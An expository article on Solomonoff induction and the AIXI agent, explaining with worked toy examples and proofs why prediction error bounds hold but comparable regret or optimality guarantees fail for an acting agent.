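# Why performance guarantees are harder to prove for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction

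## From predicting a sequence to choosing actions

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It assigns a probability to each possible next symbol of a sequence, given the symbols so far, and assumes only that some computable process, random or deterministic, produces the sequence. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that uses probabilities of the same kind to choose actions, trying to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. No computer can run either exactly, because both depend on quantities that no program can compute. Theorists study them as ideals, to find out what learning and acting could achieve if computing time were no constraint.

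The error in Solomonoff induction's probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence, is guaranteed to stay below a limit set by the complexity of the source. AIXI starts from almost the same mixture of hypotheses, but no comparable guarantee holds for its reward.

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964 and 1978. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and published a book on it in 2005. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the agent as a union of sequential decision theory and Solomonoff's theory. Sequential decision theory, in the form Richard Bellman gave it in the 1950s, specifies how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities that govern its surroundings. Solomonoff's theory provides probabilities for an agent that does not know them. AIXI uses Solomonoff's probabilities in Bellman's equations.

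### Complexity and the universal mixture

A universal machine is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can run every program. Fix one such machine and call it $U$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program with a loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. The definition extends to anything a string can encode, so $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies a probability distribution $\mu$.

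Using another universal machine changes these lengths by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on $x$. That constant can be large. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, Leike (2016) points out that it rules out any machine-independent guarantee over a finite time.

Solomonoff's way of turning complexity into probability is to feed $U$ with fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. The probability of a string $x$ is then the total chance of hitting on a program whose output begins with $x$:

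$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

The sum leaves out any program that only adds unread bits to a shorter one. Suppose a toy machine has only three programs that print anything, with lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, or 8/32, 4/32 and 1/32.

| Length of program | Output | Weight at the start | Share after seeing 0 | Share after seeing 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
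| 2 bits | 000000… | 8/32 | 8/13 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 010101… | 4/32 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| 5 bits | 011011… | 1/32 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

The first observed bit, a 0, fits all three programs, so their relative weights don't change. The second bit, a 1, eliminates the shortest program. The other two keep their ratio of four to one but predict different third bits, so the mixture gives a 0 probability 4/5 and a 1 probability 1/5. If the third bit is a 1, only the longest program is left and the mixture is certain from then on.

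The rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem. If $w(\nu)$ is the starting weight of a hypothesis $\nu$, its weight after the data $x$ is

$$w(\nu\mid x)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

In the toy case each $\nu(x)$ is either 0 or 1, so a hypothesis is either kept or eliminated. A hypothesis that involves chance loses weight more gradually. For example, the fair-coin hypothesis gives the string 01 probability 1/4, so observing 01 multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 1/4 before the division by $\xi(x)$.

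The toy probabilities sum to 13/32 instead of 1, since the remaining coin tosses spell out nothing that prints. More can go missing later. Let the longest program print 01 and then compute for ever without printing another bit. The string 01 still has the probability 5/32, but its continuations 010 and 011 now have 4/32 and 0, which together make less than 5/32. An assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. Formally, $\nu$ is a semimeasure if the empty string has a probability of at most 1 and if, for every string $x$,

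$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. If equality holds throughout, $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure. Semimeasures are unavoidable here because no general procedure can tell in advance which programs will fall silent.

With the real machine in place of the toy, $\xi$ is the universal mixture. Leike gives an equivalent form of it, a weighted sum over all semimeasures whose values some program can approximate from below:

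$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(x),\qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

This class includes every computable probability distribution. No term of the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)$ is at least as large as the term for the true source $\mu$. Therefore $\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$, a property called dominance. In the toy example, if the 5-bit program is the true source, the mixture gives the observed sequence a probability of at least 1/32, however long the sequence grows.

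### The agent and its environment

At each time step $t$, an agent outputs an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. A robot, for example, might output motor commands, observe camera images, and receive rewards as numbers that a supervisor enters. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains all the actions and percepts before step $t$.

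A policy $\pi$ gives, after every history, an action or a probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ for each action. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of the next percept after every history and action. The true environment is $\mu$. Most theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, makes assumptions such as that situations recur or that the latest observation reveals everything relevant. It often also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's theory assumes only that the environment is computable.

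Rewards over an infinite future can add up to infinity, so the theory uses a discount function, which gives each time step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k\ge 0$ such that the weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 459 steps account for 99 per cent of the remaining weight at any time step. Theorists call this number of steps the effective horizon. Under other discount functions the horizon grows over time, and with $\gamma_k=1/k^2$ it grows roughly in proportion to the time elapsed.

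The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history is the discounted reward that one should expect from that point on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ denotes the average over all futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ can produce together. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value in the same range. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the supremum of the values of all policies. If the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, some policy attains it.

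Prediction is a special case of this loop in which the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The guess affects the reward but not the sequence, and such an environment is called passive. An agent whose only hypotheses were the three toy programs would guess 0 after 01 and expect a reward of 4/5. It would have no reason to look further ahead, because no guess changes what comes later.

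Outside prediction, that short-sightedness leads to very bad decisions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of an agent that plays one chess game after another, makes one move per time step and receives a reward only at the end of a game it has won. If it considered only its immediate reward, it would play very badly.

### AIXI's choice of action

To get from the predictor to the agent, Hutter lets the programs in the mixture read the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output. The mixture then gives probabilities for percepts under given actions, and it gives no probabilities for the actions themselves. In its original form, with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, AIXI's choice at step $t$ is

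$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m})$$

where $a_{t:m}$ and $e_{t:m}$ stand for all the actions and percepts from step $t$ to step $m$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each complete possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the probability that the mixture gives to that future's percepts, given the history and the actions taken. It sums these products over every possible last percept and picks the last action that makes the sum largest. It then repeats both steps for each earlier cycle until it reaches the present, where it takes the action with the highest value. After the real percept arrives, AIXI repeats the whole calculation with the longer history.

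In the discounted version, AIXI likewise follows a policy with the highest value $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, one that would be best if $\xi$ were the true environment. This value also takes future learning into account. The probability of a percept two steps ahead depends on the imagined percept one step ahead, so every branch of the calculation contains its own Bayesian update. AIXI will therefore try an unfamiliar action if, by the mixture's estimates, what it would learn would gain it more reward than it would lose by trying the action, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

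### Four kinds of guarantee

Theorists use "performance guarantee" for several different properties. The weakest is that beliefs converge, meaning that the probabilities $\xi$ assigns to the next percept approach those of $\mu$ as the history grows. For prediction, Solomonoff proved a stronger result: the sum of the expected squared differences over all time is at most proportional to $K(\mu)$. The predictor's beliefs about the distant future also converge. Leike's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true, the probability the predictor assigns to it tends to 1, even though its history contains only finitely many birds at any time.

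A bound on total loss limits how many more mistakes a predictor makes when it bases its predictions on $\xi$ than an informed predictor that knows $\mu$. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, the informed predictor makes no mistakes, and by the bound that Leike gives, the predictor using $\xi$ makes at most about 1,400 over the whole infinite sequence. If the source is random, both go on making mistakes for ever, but the number of extra mistakes from using $\xi$ grows no faster than the square root of the number that the informed predictor makes.

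Regret is the corresponding measure for agents. It is the expected reward that the agent loses compared with the policy that is best for $\mu$ from the start. Over $m$ steps, without discounting, it equals

$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]$$

where $\pi^{\xi}$ is AIXI's policy. The two averages run over different histories. The best policy takes its own actions and meets its own consequences, and it may soon be in a situation that AIXI never sees. In a passive environment this difference disappears, because the informed and the uninformed predictor face the same sequence whatever they guess. A bound on a predictor's excess loss is for that reason already a bound on its regret.

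Eventually optimal behaviour is an easier standard to meet. It requires that the gap $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ tend to zero, where both values are conditioned on the history the agent has actually produced. Suppose a robot drives off a cliff on its first day and can do nothing afterwards to affect its reward. It loses reward on every later day compared with a robot that stayed on the road, so its undiscounted regret grows without limit. But after the fall all its actions are equally good, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as optimal from then on.

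For prediction, beliefs converge and excess loss is bounded, and the proofs use only one property of the source, its complexity. It does not follow that AIXI's regret is bounded, or even that its behaviour is eventually optimal, although AIXI has much the same mixture, updates it by the same rule and always takes the action that the mixture rates highest.

Hutter recognized early that the convergence of beliefs carries over to the agent by the same reasoning, with the actions as "pure spectators" in the proof, but that bounds like the predictor's loss bound "can hold for no active agent". Because this negative result applies to every agent, a flaw specific to AIXI's formula cannot be the whole explanation. Hutter found that when an agent's actions have consequences, no useful bound on lost reward depends on $K(\mu)$ alone, so a theorem must either assume more about the environment or cover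 a narrower class of problems. He still claimed that AIXI is universally optimal, but as something he expected rather than a theorem, and he conceded that it was hard even to specify what such a theorem should state.

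## How the prediction bound is proved

At step $t$ the predictor has seen the symbols $x_{<t}=x_1\ldots x_{t-1}$, and its probability for the next symbol is

$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}$$

where $x_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ symbols. Solomonoff's theorem limits the sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between this probability and the true one. The proof combines dominance with the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and it is easiest to follow for a source that involves no chance.

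### A source without randomness

Suppose a program generates the sequence, as one can for the binary digits of π. Each symbol then has true probability 1, and the mixture's error at step $t$ is $1-\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$.

Multiply the mixture's probabilities for the first $n$ symbols together. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is simply $\xi(x_{1:n})$. By dominance this is at least $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the whole sequence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

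$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=-\ln\xi(x_{1:n})\le K\ln 2$$

Every term on the left is nonnegative and the right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the terms sum to at most $K\ln 2$ however long the sequence is.

To get from logarithms to squared errors, the proof uses the inequality $(1-a)^2\le-\tfrac12\ln a$ for $0<a\le1$. The right side minus the left is 0 at $a=1$, and its derivative, $-(1-2a)^2/2a$, is never positive, so the difference cannot be negative at any smaller $a$. With $a=\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ this gives

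$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\le\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K$$

Hutter writes the whole argument in one line. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms tend to zero, so the mixture's probability for the correct next digit tends to 1.

The toy machine with three programs shows the accounting. Let the 5-bit program, which prints 011011…, be the true source.

| Step | Symbol | Mixture's probability | Minus its logarithm | Squared error |
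|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13/32 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/13 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| all later steps | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | product 1/32 | 3.47 | 1.37 |

The logarithms add up to exactly $5\ln2\approx3.47$, because after the third symbol only the true program is left. The squared errors add up to 1.37, below the limit of 1.73.

A similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses by a predictor that always guesses the symbol to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. If the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so $\xi(x_{1:t})$ is at most half of $\xi(x_{<t})$. The mixture's probability for the sequence starts no higher than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, so it can halve at most $K$ times, and the predictor can make at most $K$ mistakes. For a program of 1,000 bits, this lowers the limit on mistakes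 from about 1,400 to 1,000.

Hutter gives this argument in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* and shows that the bound can't be improved in general. His example uses $2^n$ binary sequences, one for each possible beginning of length $n$. Every deterministic predictor gets all of the first $n$ steps wrong on one of these sequences. A mixture that gives all the sequences equal weight makes at most $n$ mistakes, so no predictor does better in the worst case.

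### A source with randomness

If the source tosses coins, no predictor can bring its probability for the next symbol up to 1. The right standard is then the true probability $\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, and the proof measures the distance to it by relative entropy:

$$d_t=\sum_{x_t}\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

The quantity $d_t$ is the average, under $\mu$, of the logarithm of the ratio of $\mu$'s probability for the next symbol to $\xi$'s. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ. If $\mu$ is a fair coin and $\xi$ gives a 0 the probability 0.7, then $d_t\approx0.087$.

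Dominance now takes its general form, $\xi(x_{1:n})\ge2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x_{1:n})$. Dividing and taking logarithms gives, for every string,

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\le K(\mu)\ln2$$

The chain rule splits both probabilities on the left into products of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of one-step logarithms. Averaging each of these over the next symbol yields $d_t$. If $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all sequences that $\mu$ generates, then

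$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\Big]\le K(\mu)\ln2$$

Bayes' theorem explains why the total is finite. Each new symbol multiplies the weight of the true source by $\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})/\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, so $d_t$ is the average amount by which the logarithm of that weight rises at step $t$. This average rise is positive whenever the mixture's prediction differs from the true source's. The total rise is limited because the weight starts at $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and cannot exceed 1.

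The last step goes from relative entropy to squared error. For two symbols, write $y$ for the true probability of a 0 and $z$ for the mixture's. The inequality is

$$2(y-z)^2\;\le\;y\ln\frac yz+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

With $y$ fixed, the right side minus the left side is zero at $z=y$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $(z-y)\big(\tfrac{1}{z(1-z)}-4\big)$. Since $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until $z$ reaches $y$ and rises afterwards, so it is never negative, which proves the inequality. In the coin example the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.087. If $\xi$ is a semimeasure and its two probabilities sum to less than 1, the missing probability only makes $d_t$ larger, so the inequality still holds.

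Putting the steps together gives Solomonoff's theorem:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\tfrac12\ln2\cdot K(\mu)$$

Hutter credits the result to Solomonoff's 1978 paper and states it up to an additive constant. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives the general proof, for any finite alphabet and any weights. In that proof, the squared errors are summed over all symbols, and the bound is $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true source. With two symbols, this sum counts every error twice, which explains the missing factor of one half.

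For a source with $K(\mu)=100$ bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35, so the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most $35/0.1^2$, or about 3,500. The theorem does not limit when those steps occur, so they may lie far apart, and some may come very late.

The theorem also bounds only an average, so a single run could exceed the bound. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) reports a later result that makes large excesses very improbable. It uses a different distance, $h_t=\sum_{x_t}\big(\sqrt{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\big)^2$. Under this result, the probability that the sum of all $h_t$ exceeds $K(\mu)\ln2$ by more than $c$ is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For $c=10$ that is less than 0.7 per cent.

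Other starting weights could give a smaller bound for a particular source, since raising a source's weight lowers its bound. But the weights must not add up to more than 1, so lowering the bound for one source raises it for others. Hutter compares $2^{-K(\nu)}$ with any alternative $v(\nu)$ whose values a short program can approximate from below. By a standard theorem on complexity, $K(\nu)$ exceeds $\log_2(1/v(\nu))$ by at most a constant, which is the same for all sources. Solomonoff's weights therefore give every source a bound within a constant of the best that any such alternative could give.

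### From accurate probabilities to small losses

People usually want forecasts in order to decide something. In Hutter's example, someone chooses every day between an umbrella and sunglasses, with these losses:

| Action | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the probability of rain is $p$, the umbrella has an expected loss of $0.1+0.2p$ and the sunglasses have one of $p$, so the umbrella is better when $p$ is above 1/8. Suppose the true probability is 10 per cent and the mixture puts it at 15 per cent. A predictor that uses $\mu$ chooses the sunglasses, with an expected loss of 0.10. The predictor that uses $\xi$ chooses the umbrella, with an expected loss of 0.12. The small error in the forecast changes the decision but adds only 0.02 to the expected loss, because the two actions have nearly equal expected losses close to the threshold.

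This holds for any losses between 0 and 1. Write $\ell(x,a)$ for the loss from action $a$ when the next symbol is $x$, and let $a^{\mu}$ and $a^{\xi}$ be the actions with the smallest expected loss under $\mu$ and under $\xi$ after the same history. Changing from $a^{\xi}$ to $a^{\mu}$ cannot reduce the expected loss under $\xi$. With every probability conditional on that history, it follows that

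$$\sum_x\mu(x)\big[\ell(x,a^{\xi})-\ell(x,a^{\mu})\big]\le\sum_x\big[\mu(x)-\xi(x)\big]\big[\ell(x,a^{\xi})-\ell(x,a^{\mu})\big]\le\sum_x|\mu(x)-\xi(x)|\le\sqrt{2d_t}$$

The left side is the extra loss at one step. Adding up the roots over $n$ steps bounds the total extra loss by $\sqrt{2n\ln2\,K(\mu)}$, a form of bound that Merhav and Feder had already derived. This bound grows with $n$ even when the informed predictor loses nothing.

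Hutter replaced the number of steps by $L$, the total expected loss of the predictor that knows $\mu$. His proof shows that at every step, and for every constant $A>0$, the loss of the predictor using $\xi$ is at most $(1+A)$ times the informed predictor's loss plus $(2+1/A)\,d_t$. Most of the work lies in checking this inequality, first for two symbols and then for any finite number. Summing over the steps and choosing $A=\sqrt{\ln2\,K(\mu)/L}$, which makes the result smallest, gives

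$$0\le L^{\xi}-L\le2\ln2\,K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\,\ln2\,K(\mu)}$$

where $L^{\xi}$ is the total expected loss of the predictor using $\xi$. Take $K(\mu)=100$ bits and $L=10{,}000$. The first term is about 139 and the second about 1,665, so the excess is at most about 1,804, or 18 per cent of $L$. At $L=1{,}000{,}000$ the limit is about 16,790, which is less than 2 per cent. If the informed predictor never loses anything, only the 139 remains.

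The square root in the bound is unavoidable in general. Hutter constructs a family of sources that toss a slightly biased coin at each step, where the direction of the bias follows a pattern the predictor does not know. For every deterministic predictor, some source in the family causes at least half as many extra mistakes as a slightly sharper version of the bound allows. The bias is hard to detect because the two symbols are nearly equally probable at every step. When $\mu$'s probabilities always differ from 1/2 by more than some fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of extra mistakes over all time is at most $\ln2\,K(\mu)/\varepsilon^2$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is about 6,900, however many mistakes the informed predictor makes.

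The 2007 paper gives a version of the bound in terms of square roots, $\sqrt{L^{\xi}}-\sqrt{L}\le\sqrt{2\ln2\,K(\mu)}$. With the figures above, it allows an excess of about 2,490, so it does not improve the bound on the total. But it comes with a limit on the sum of the squared one-step differences between the roots, which implies that the losses at individual steps converge as well. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) mentions further improved bounds that depend on a modified definition of conditional complexity.

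Loss bounds translate directly into bounds on reward. Hutter applies them to games of chance in which a player bets, sees the outcome and wins or loses money. If the best informed strategy earns $\bar p$ per round on average and the profits of single rounds vary over a range $\Delta$, a player who relies on $\xi$ is ahead after a number of rounds proportional to $(\Delta/\bar p)^2K(\mu)$. Hutter explains informally that the player has about $K(\mu)$ bits to learn and must receive each bit many times because noise in the profits makes it hard to detect.

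### What the proofs take from prediction

The loss bound compares two predictors after the same history and then averages over histories. This works only in a passive environment, one that the predictors' actions don't affect, and Hutter states that assumption. If wearing sunglasses caused rain, the two predictors could soon have different histories, and a bound on the difference in their losses after a shared history would no longer bound the difference in their total losses.

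After observing each symbol, the predictor also knows the loss that every other action would have incurred. Someone who wore sunglasses in the rain incurs a loss of 1.0 and knows that the loss with an umbrella would have been 0.3. The predictor collects the same evidence whichever action it takes, so it never has to accept a loss to gain information. Accordingly, $d_t$ depends on the history and the two distributions, but not on the action.

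Mistakes are also informative. In the deterministic case, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, so the predictor can make only a limited number of them. With a random source, a single wrong guess may be bad luck. But the predictor does worse than one that knows $\mu$ only where $\xi$ and $\mu$ disagree, and wherever they disagree, the weight of the true source tends to rise. The proof doesn't carry over to an agent that can lose reward while correctly predicting everything it sees. Even when AIXI's task is to guess the symbols of a sequence, the known bound on its mistakes is exponential in $K(\mu)$ rather than proportional to it.

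The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction. By the invariance theorem, switching machines raises the complexity of any source by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. If that program is 100 bits long, the limit on the total squared error rises by about 35. With $K(\mu)=100$ on the old machine and $L=10{,}000$, the limit on the excess loss rises from about 1,804 to about 2,632. An unfavourable machine delays learning but cannot prevent it, whereas for AIXI it can permanently determine the agent's behaviour.

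How long the delay may be depends on the size of the constant. The 2007 paper treats a constant of 100 as reasonable and perhaps even one of $2^{30}$, but not one of $2^{500}$. With a constant of $2^{30}$ bits, the bound would allow more than a billion mistakes on a very simple sequence. Hutter considers identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

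### Where convergence is slow or fails

Predictions can still be poor at particular times even though the total error is finite. For a deterministic sequence, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the mixture assigns the correct symbol a probability above $1 - 1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The exceptions are steps whose number has a short description. Hutter reports that the probability of a wrong symbol at step $t$ cannot fall faster than about $2^{-K(t)}$.

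A rival hypothesis shows why. It is the program that generates the true sequence, with an added instruction to print the wrong symbol at step $t$. This program is longer by about $K(t)$ bits, the number needed to specify $t$. It agrees with all the data before step $t$, so it still has its full weight when that step arrives, about $2^{-K(t)}$ times the weight of the true program. Most numbers near $2^{1000}$ take about 1,000 bits to specify, but $2^{1000}$ itself takes perhaps a few dozen. At step $2^{1000}$, the mixture therefore gives the wrong symbol far more probability than at most nearby steps. This is compatible with the theorem because the sum of $2^{-K(t)}$ over all $t$ is at most 1.

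The theorem implies only that $\xi$ converges to $\mu$ with probability 1, so it also allows convergence to fail on a set of sequences that has probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik showed that it can fail even on some Martin-Löf random sequences, which are typical of $\mu$ in the usual formal sense, meaning that they pass every statistical test for $\mu$ that a program can carry out. The literature had contained a proof that the mixture converges on all such sequences, but Hutter had already found a gap in it.

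They also constructed non-universal mixtures that do converge on every random sequence, though for one of them the known bound on the speed of convergence is doubly exponentially worse than Solomonoff's. As of 2009, it was still unknown whether some universal mixture converges on all random sequences. None of this weakens the bounds on expected error and expected loss, because the random sequences on which convergence fails have a total probability of zero and so contribute nothing to an average.

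Another limitation is that the convergence result is weaker for symbols that do not occur. Along the sequence that $\mu$ generates, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one tends to 1. For other symbols only the difference is sure to vanish, and Hutter gives an example in which the ratio grows without limit. The example has two hypotheses, the true source $\mu$, which produces a 1 at step $t$ with probability $1/(2t^3)$, and $\nu$, which gives that 1 the probability $1/(2t^2)$. Both make it quite likely that no 1 ever appears. If none does, and the two start with equal weights, $\nu$'s share of the total weight settles at about 44 per cent. At step 1,000 the mixture's probability for a 1 is then more than 400 times too high, and the factor keeps growing in proportion to $t$. This adds almost nothing to a predictor's loss, because both probabilities are tiny and the 1 does not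 occur.

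## What AIXI learns about the actions it takes and the actions it does not

The proof of Solomonoff's bound also works for an agent if the probabilities are conditioned on the agent's actions. It shows that AIXI learns to estimate correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring. To choose well, AIXI also needs correct estimates for behaviour it does not adopt, but the proof does not guarantee these.

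### The entropy argument with actions as conditions

A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together determine how probable each history is. Leike defines this history distribution as the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The mixture has a history distribution $\xi^{\pi}$ of the same form, and dominance also holds for it. For any sequence of actions, the mixture assigns the percepts at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns them. Multiplying both sides by the policy's probabilities for those actions preserves the inequality, so $\xi^{\pi}(h_{<t})\ge2^{-K(\mu)}\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})$.

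In the ratio of the two distributions the policy's probabilities cancel. What remains is a product of one-step ratios for percepts, and its logarithm is again a sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\ln\frac{\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}=\ln\frac{\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})}{\xi^{\pi}(h_{<t})}\le K(\mu)\ln2$$

For any action $a$, whether or not the agent takes it, let $d_k(a)$ be the relative entropy between $\mu$'s and $\xi$'s probabilities for the percept that would follow $a$ at step $k$. Averaging the sum over histories gives

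$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[d_k(a_k)\big]\le K(\mu)\ln2$$

This is the prediction bound with a different average. Here $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the average over the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$, and $a_k$ is the action $\pi$ takes at step $k$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69, whether the agent is AIXI, acts at random or always presses the same button. The proof requires only that the policy be a fixed rule for turning histories into actions. AIXI meets this requirement because its rule stays the same even as its behaviour changes with learning.

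The agent's choices are not evidence about the environment. In Bayes' theorem, $\nu$'s and $\xi$'s probabilities for the percept are both conditioned on the action, so only the percept can change the weights.

### From the next percept to the whole future

To evaluate a policy, the agent needs $\mu$ and $\xi$ to agree on the probabilities of long-run events, such as "the reward will stay above 1/2 from now on". Accurate probabilities for the next percept are not enough, because a policy's value depends on the entire future, and small errors at single steps can add up over hundreds of steps.

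The standard measure of such agreement is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event:

$$D(h_{<t})=\sup_{A}\big|\mu^{\pi}(A\mid h_{<t})-\xi^{\pi}(A\mid h_{<t})\big|$$

Here $A$ ranges over all events about the infinite future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this distance tends to zero, with probability 1 under the true distribution, if the learner assigns probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero. Theorists call this result the merging of opinions. Dominance guarantees the condition, because $\mu^{\pi}(A)$ is at most $2^{K(\mu)}\xi^{\pi}(A)$, so $\mu^{\pi}(A)$ is zero whenever $\xi^{\pi}(A)$ is.

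The proof follows the ratio $Z_t=\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})/\xi^{\pi}(h_{<t})$. If $\xi^{\pi}$ generates the history, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its present value. A process with this property is a martingale, and dominance keeps this one between 0 and $2^{K(\mu)}$. Bounded martingales converge with probability 1, so $Z_t$ has a limit $Z_{\infty}$, and on histories that $\mu^{\pi}$ generates the limit is almost surely positive. For every event $A$,

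$$\mu^{\pi}(A\mid h_{<t})-\xi^{\pi}(A\mid h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{Z_{\infty}}{Z_t}-1\Big)\mathbf 1_A\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big]$$

where $\mathbf 1_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. The difference is therefore no larger than the relative change that the ratio is still expected to undergo. If $\mu$ and $\xi$ still disagreed substantially about some future event, finding out whether it happens would move the ratio again, and a ratio that has settled leaves no room for this. Since the limit on the difference does not depend on $A$, the two distributions converge for all events at once. (Where the mixture's probabilities sum to less than 1, one can treat the missing part as the probability that the percepts stop.)

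The result for values takes one more line. The normalised discounted reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the averages of such a number under two distributions cannot differ by more than the distance between the distributions. Therefore

$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big|\le D(h_{<t})\to0$$

with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter's 2005 book contains an earlier version as Theorem 5.36. According to Leike, that version states convergence in mean, which is weaker, and Leike's own theorem also covers learners other than the Bayesian mixture.

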